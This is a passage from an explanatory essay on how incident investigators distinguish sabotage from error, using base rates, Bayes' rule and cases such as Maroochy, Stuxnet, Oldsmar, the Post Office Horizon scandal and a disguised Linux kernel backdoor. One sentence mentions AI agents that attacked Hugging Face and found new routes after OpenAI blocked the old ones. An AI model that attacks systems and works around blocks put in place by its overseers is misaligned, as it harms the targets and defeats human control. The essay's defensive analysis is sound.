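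Finance has a similar pattern. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers 3,383 major incidents at banks, insurers and other financial firms. System failures caused half of them, external events 32 per cent, process failures 19 per cent and human error 12 per cent. Cybersecurity incidents made up 10 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a firm can choose several causes. Each firm affected by an event reports it separately, so a single broken storage system at a European payment service in February 2025 counts many times. The count omits about 15 per cent of the year's reported incidents because the firms had not sent a final report in time, and those may include some of the hardest to diagnose.

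In *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*, Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, attributes 716 of 1,205 data breaches (59 per cent) to malicious or criminal activity. It counts only breaches likely to cause serious harm to the people whose data was exposed. But public bodies in New South Wales blamed human error for 87 per cent of their breaches and malicious attacks for 24 per cent, with some breaches attributed to both, according to the Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *MNDB Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026). The snapshot covers only 87 notifications over six months.

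Changes in reporting can also alter the recorded share of malicious incidents. In ENISA's figures for all sectors, malicious actions overtook system failures in 2025 after trailing them for years. Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency team objects, in CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), that it is impossible to tell why from the published data. In Austria's own data, voluntary reports contain a much higher share of malicious activity than compulsory ones. A country that persuaded more organisations to report voluntarily could therefore raise its malicious share even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

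### From a base rate to a probability

An investigator can use the base rate, the share of similar incidents that were malicious, as a starting probability and then adjust it for the evidence. In the telecom figures, the base rate is 8 per cent. Of the 188 incidents, 41 involved a cut cable, and companies classed seven of those as malicious. Learning that a cable was cut therefore raises the probability of malice from 8 per cent to 17 per cent, but most cut cables still have an innocent cause, such as accidental damage by a digger.

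Suppose 5 per cent of overdoses at plants like this one are sabotage. The log shows that somebody used the dismissed contractor's account on the night of the overdose. Suppose such a login turns up in 60 per cent of sabotage cases and 6 per cent of accidents, perhaps because colleagues still use his password. The evidence is then ten times likelier under sabotage. Out of 1,000 overdoses:

- 50 are sabotage, and 30 of these have the login.
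- 950 are accidents, and 57 of these have the login.

30 of the 87 overdoses with the login are sabotage, or about 34 per cent. The login is strong evidence of sabotage, but an accident is still nearly twice as likely because accidents were much more common to begin with.

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply using odds. The odds of sabotage start at 5 to 95. Multiplying by ten gives 50 to 95, which is again 34 per cent. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise the probability to 84 per cent. Two findings are not independent if one explains the other. If colleagues often use the contractor's account to change doses, a dose change made from that account adds little to the evidence of the login.

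The result depends heavily on which base rate the investigator chooses.

| Base rate | Where it comes from | After evidence ten times likelier under malice |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | The example above | 34% |
| **8%** | EU telecom incidents, 2024 | 47% |
| **10%** | Cybersecurity incidents in EU finance, 2025 | 53% |
| **59%** | Australian data breaches, 2025 | 94% |

None of these figures covers chlorine overdoses, but the telecom figure is probably the closest because it also covers failures of a physical service. An investigator from a data-breach team may start from a figure near the bottom of the table without noticing.

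### Which evidence discriminates

Evidence helps investigators tell sabotage from error only if it is more likely under one than the other. The number of people who fell ill does not help, because planted code and a unit mistake can cause the same dose. A wrong unit in the code does not help much either, since a saboteur could have put it there. Motive is weaker evidence than it seems, because most plants, including many where nothing has gone wrong, have a former employee with a grievance.

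Access records are more useful because they narrow down who could have acted. However, they only identify an account, and someone other than its owner may have used it.

The timing of failures can suggest either error or sabotage. An overdose every time the plant draws on its reserve tank suggests a programming error. Overdoses that happen only on nights when a particular person is in the building suggest sabotage by that person, as long as the investigator also checks the nights when that person was there and nothing happened.

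Repeated bad commands are most informative after somebody changes the system. If engineers block one route and the commands start arriving by another, something is adapting to the block, which a stuck relay cannot do. Investigators can no longer assume that a person is doing the adapting, because the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face also found new routes after OpenAI closed the old ones.

Concealment before the harm is strong evidence of sabotage, because someone who switches off logging an hour before an overdose probably knew it was coming. Concealment afterwards is much weaker evidence, because an operator who mistakenly typed 20 instead of 2.0 also has a reason to delete the entry.

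### Sabotage taken for malfunction

Early in 2000, the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms did not reach the central computer. Hunter Watertech, a contractor, had recently installed the control system. According to Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, the engineer in charge of the sewage system recalled that it was easier at first to blame installation errors. But after the software was completely reinstalled, the pump settings kept changing in ways the system could not have caused by itself.

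The system kept no log, so the engineers could see very little until they installed a program to record the radio traffic. One of them, a Mr Yager, traced the bad messages to pumping station 14, inspected it and found it working properly. He then changed its number to 3, so that any further message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March he caught the false station sending messages and excluded them. The sender then shut Yager's computer out of the network for a short time and came back as station 1.

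On 23 April police stopped a car driven by Vitek Boden, who had been Hunter Watertech's site supervisor until he resigned in December. The council had turned him down for a job in January. The car contained a laptop, a two-way radio and one of Hunter Watertech's control computers, set to identify itself as station 4, the identity the intruder had used that evening. The laptop's startup and shutdown times also matched the attacks in Yager's log.

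At his trial, Boden argued that a malfunction or a mistake by council staff could have produced some of the messages. He pointed to identical messages sent from two other addresses on the same day. Engineers testified that maintenance staff had sent those while trying to repair the damage, so the repair work had left traces like those of the attack. Queensland Judgments (2002) records that the court convicted him on 30 counts and sentenced him to two years in prison.

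Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the council's costs at A$176,000 and Hunter Watertech's at more than A$500,000. The wrong diagnosis accounts for only part of these costs. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed on 26 March, ten days after the engineers had confirmed that someone was sabotaging the system, when the radio network was still open to anyone with the right equipment.

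The attackers behind Stuxnet designed it to look like a malfunction. At Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, the malware changed the speed of the centrifuges for short periods, weeks apart, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The attackers took advantage of the fact that these centrifuges often broke anyway, which made an innocent explanation more plausible.

Iran has published no inquiry, so the evidence about its first diagnosis is second-hand. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that the Iranians had blamed faulty parts and their own engineers, and had dismissed some staff. The evidence that changed the diagnosis came from outside the plant. In June 2010 a Belarusian security company found the malware while investigating why an Iranian customer's computers kept restarting. Later that year, researchers at the security company Symantec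 worked out that the malware attacked only equipment running motors at unusually high speeds, which fits enrichment centrifuges. By then Iran may have had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, according to an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group.

### Ordinary activity taken for an attack

In November 2011 a water pump burned out at a small utility near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman found in the control system's log that someone had logged in from Russia five months earlier. A state intelligence centre reported that hackers had broken in and destroyed the pump. Joe Weiss, who co-wrote the Maroochy study, made the report public, and newspapers described what seemed to be the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

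The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. The utility had asked him to look at some data while he was on holiday in Russia, so he logged in from there. His user name was in the log beside the Russian address, but nobody at the intelligence centre had phoned him. After federal investigators spoke to him and examined the equipment, they announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2012 that Department of Homeland Security officials had meanwhile repeated the false story as fact in an intelligence briefing to Congress.

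The login from Russia was weak evidence of sabotage because the repairman found it while searching months of records for anything odd. If a log contains an average of one odd but innocent entry a month, someone who searches five months of it has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding a strange entry is therefore almost as likely after an ordinary breakdown as after an attack, even though a login from Russia might seem at least ten times more likely after an attack. A login minutes before the pump failed would have been much stronger evidence.

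The reported intrusion at Oldsmar, Florida, seemed better supported because it had a witness. On 5 February 2021 an operator at the town's water plant reported seeing the cursor move across his screen and the setting for sodium hydroxide, which makes water less acidic, rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He changed it back at once, and nobody was harmed. The county sheriff announced three days later that an intruder had tried to poison the water.

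In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, said that the FBI had found no sign of outside access and that the operator had probably changed the setting himself by accident. The FBI said only that it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Neither statement establishes what happened. Finding no sign of an intrusion is weak evidence that none occurred if the plant kept poor records of remote access, and the FBI has not published what it examined.

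The direct consequence was mostly months of investigation. But people had already cited Oldsmar as proof that such attacks happen, including researchers who used it to support their attack tree for a water network. Counting it as an attack raises the estimated base rate, which makes the next overdose look a little more suspicious.

### Software faults taken for theft

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in British post offices in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, soon found shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office usually first blamed theft, false accounting or carelessness. It demanded that sub-postmasters make up the shortfalls and prosecuted hundreds of them.

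Suppose that in one year 10 out of 10,000 sub-postmasters steal money, and software faults create false shortfalls at another 100 branches. In this invented example, a shortfall has only a 9 per cent chance of being theft, but an investigator who ruled out software faults would blame the sub-postmaster every time. English courts came close to ruling out such faults, because they presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records a sub-postmaster would have needed to produce that evidence.

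Similar shortfalls also appeared across the country, which should have suggested a common cause. Many sub-postmasters later testified that Post Office staff had told them nobody else was having problems. Some had signed accounts they knew were wrong, because they could not open the next day without balancing the books. Prosecutors treated this as dishonesty, but these sub-postmasters were concealing losses that had already appeared and that they could not explain.

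The explanation for the shortfalls changed after 555 claimants, led by former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. An entry in a branch's accounts was therefore weak evidence of what anyone at the branch had done. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and failing to disclose what it knew. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions in 2024.

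Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of the public inquiry's report in July 2025. He put the number of people convicted at about 1,000 and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. By June 2025, compensation had reached about £1 billion.

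### A backdoor disguised as a typing error

Landwehr and colleagues hold that investigators can recognise a disguised malicious flaw in practice. An attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel is a good test of this view, because the code looked like one of the most common programming mistakes.

In November 2003, two new lines appeared in a function that lets one program wait for another. They seemed to reject an unusual combination of settings if the user was root, the account with full control of the machine. Root has user number 0, so the check should have read `current->uid == 0`, but it read `current->uid = 0`. In C, `==` compares two values, while `=` assigns a value. The line therefore gave root's powers to anyone who called the function with those settings, without producing an error message.

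A careful reader might have been suspicious, because there was no obvious reason to refuse those settings to root alone. But this is an inference about what the programmer probably wanted. If accused of sabotage, he could have replied that he had mistyped a pointless check.

The development records were much stronger evidence. Linux developers kept their main copy of the code in a system called BitKeeper, and a server made a second copy for people who preferred another tool. The new lines were only in the second copy, had no matching approval in the main one, and carried the name of a developer who had not written them. Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, noticed the mismatch, and developers removed the lines within about a day. Nobody has publicly identified the person who added them.

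This case supports Landwehr and colleagues' conclusion better than their reason for it. They argued that nobody writes a Trojan horse by accident, but somebody could easily have written this line by accident. The way it was submitted revealed the sabotage. If a trusted maintainer had submitted the same line in the usual way, as one did with the XZ Utils backdoor, the records would have looked like those of an authorised person making an ordinary mistake.

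### Working rules

Investigators need records that start before the trouble does and that suspects cannot change. At Maroochy, the engineers had to start logging after the faults had begun, and Horizon's accounts could be changed without the branch seeing it. The water plant could send a copy of every dosing command, with the account that issued it, to a separate machine where neither operators nor contractors can edit the records. After an overdose, staff should copy the controller's memory and code before reinstalling anything, and label their own test commands so nobody later mistakes them for an attack.

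It also helps to list several explanations at the start, each with a finding that would count against it. For the planted code, that finding might be an identical overdose on a spare controller running the version from before the contractor's last change. For the typing slip, it might be a log with no entry from the operator's screen. Somebody should then look for those findings, starting with the easiest to check, which in Illinois would have taken one phone call.

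Reporting forms can push investigators to name a cause before they have established it. The European Supervisory Authorities give financial firms five kinds of root cause to choose from, with no option for "not yet known". An investigator who has to choose early may spend the following weeks defending that choice, much as investigators may stop looking once they have written "operator error".

Repairs should begin before investigators know the motive. A 34 per cent chance of sabotage is far too low to justify accusing the contractor, but it is more than enough to justify cancelling his account. If cancelling it costs £50 and another overdose would cost £1 million, doing so is worthwhile as long as the chance of preventing an overdose is at least 1 in 20,000. The plant can also set a dose limit straight away. At Oldsmar, a limit would have blocked the setting of 11,100 regardless of who entered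 it.
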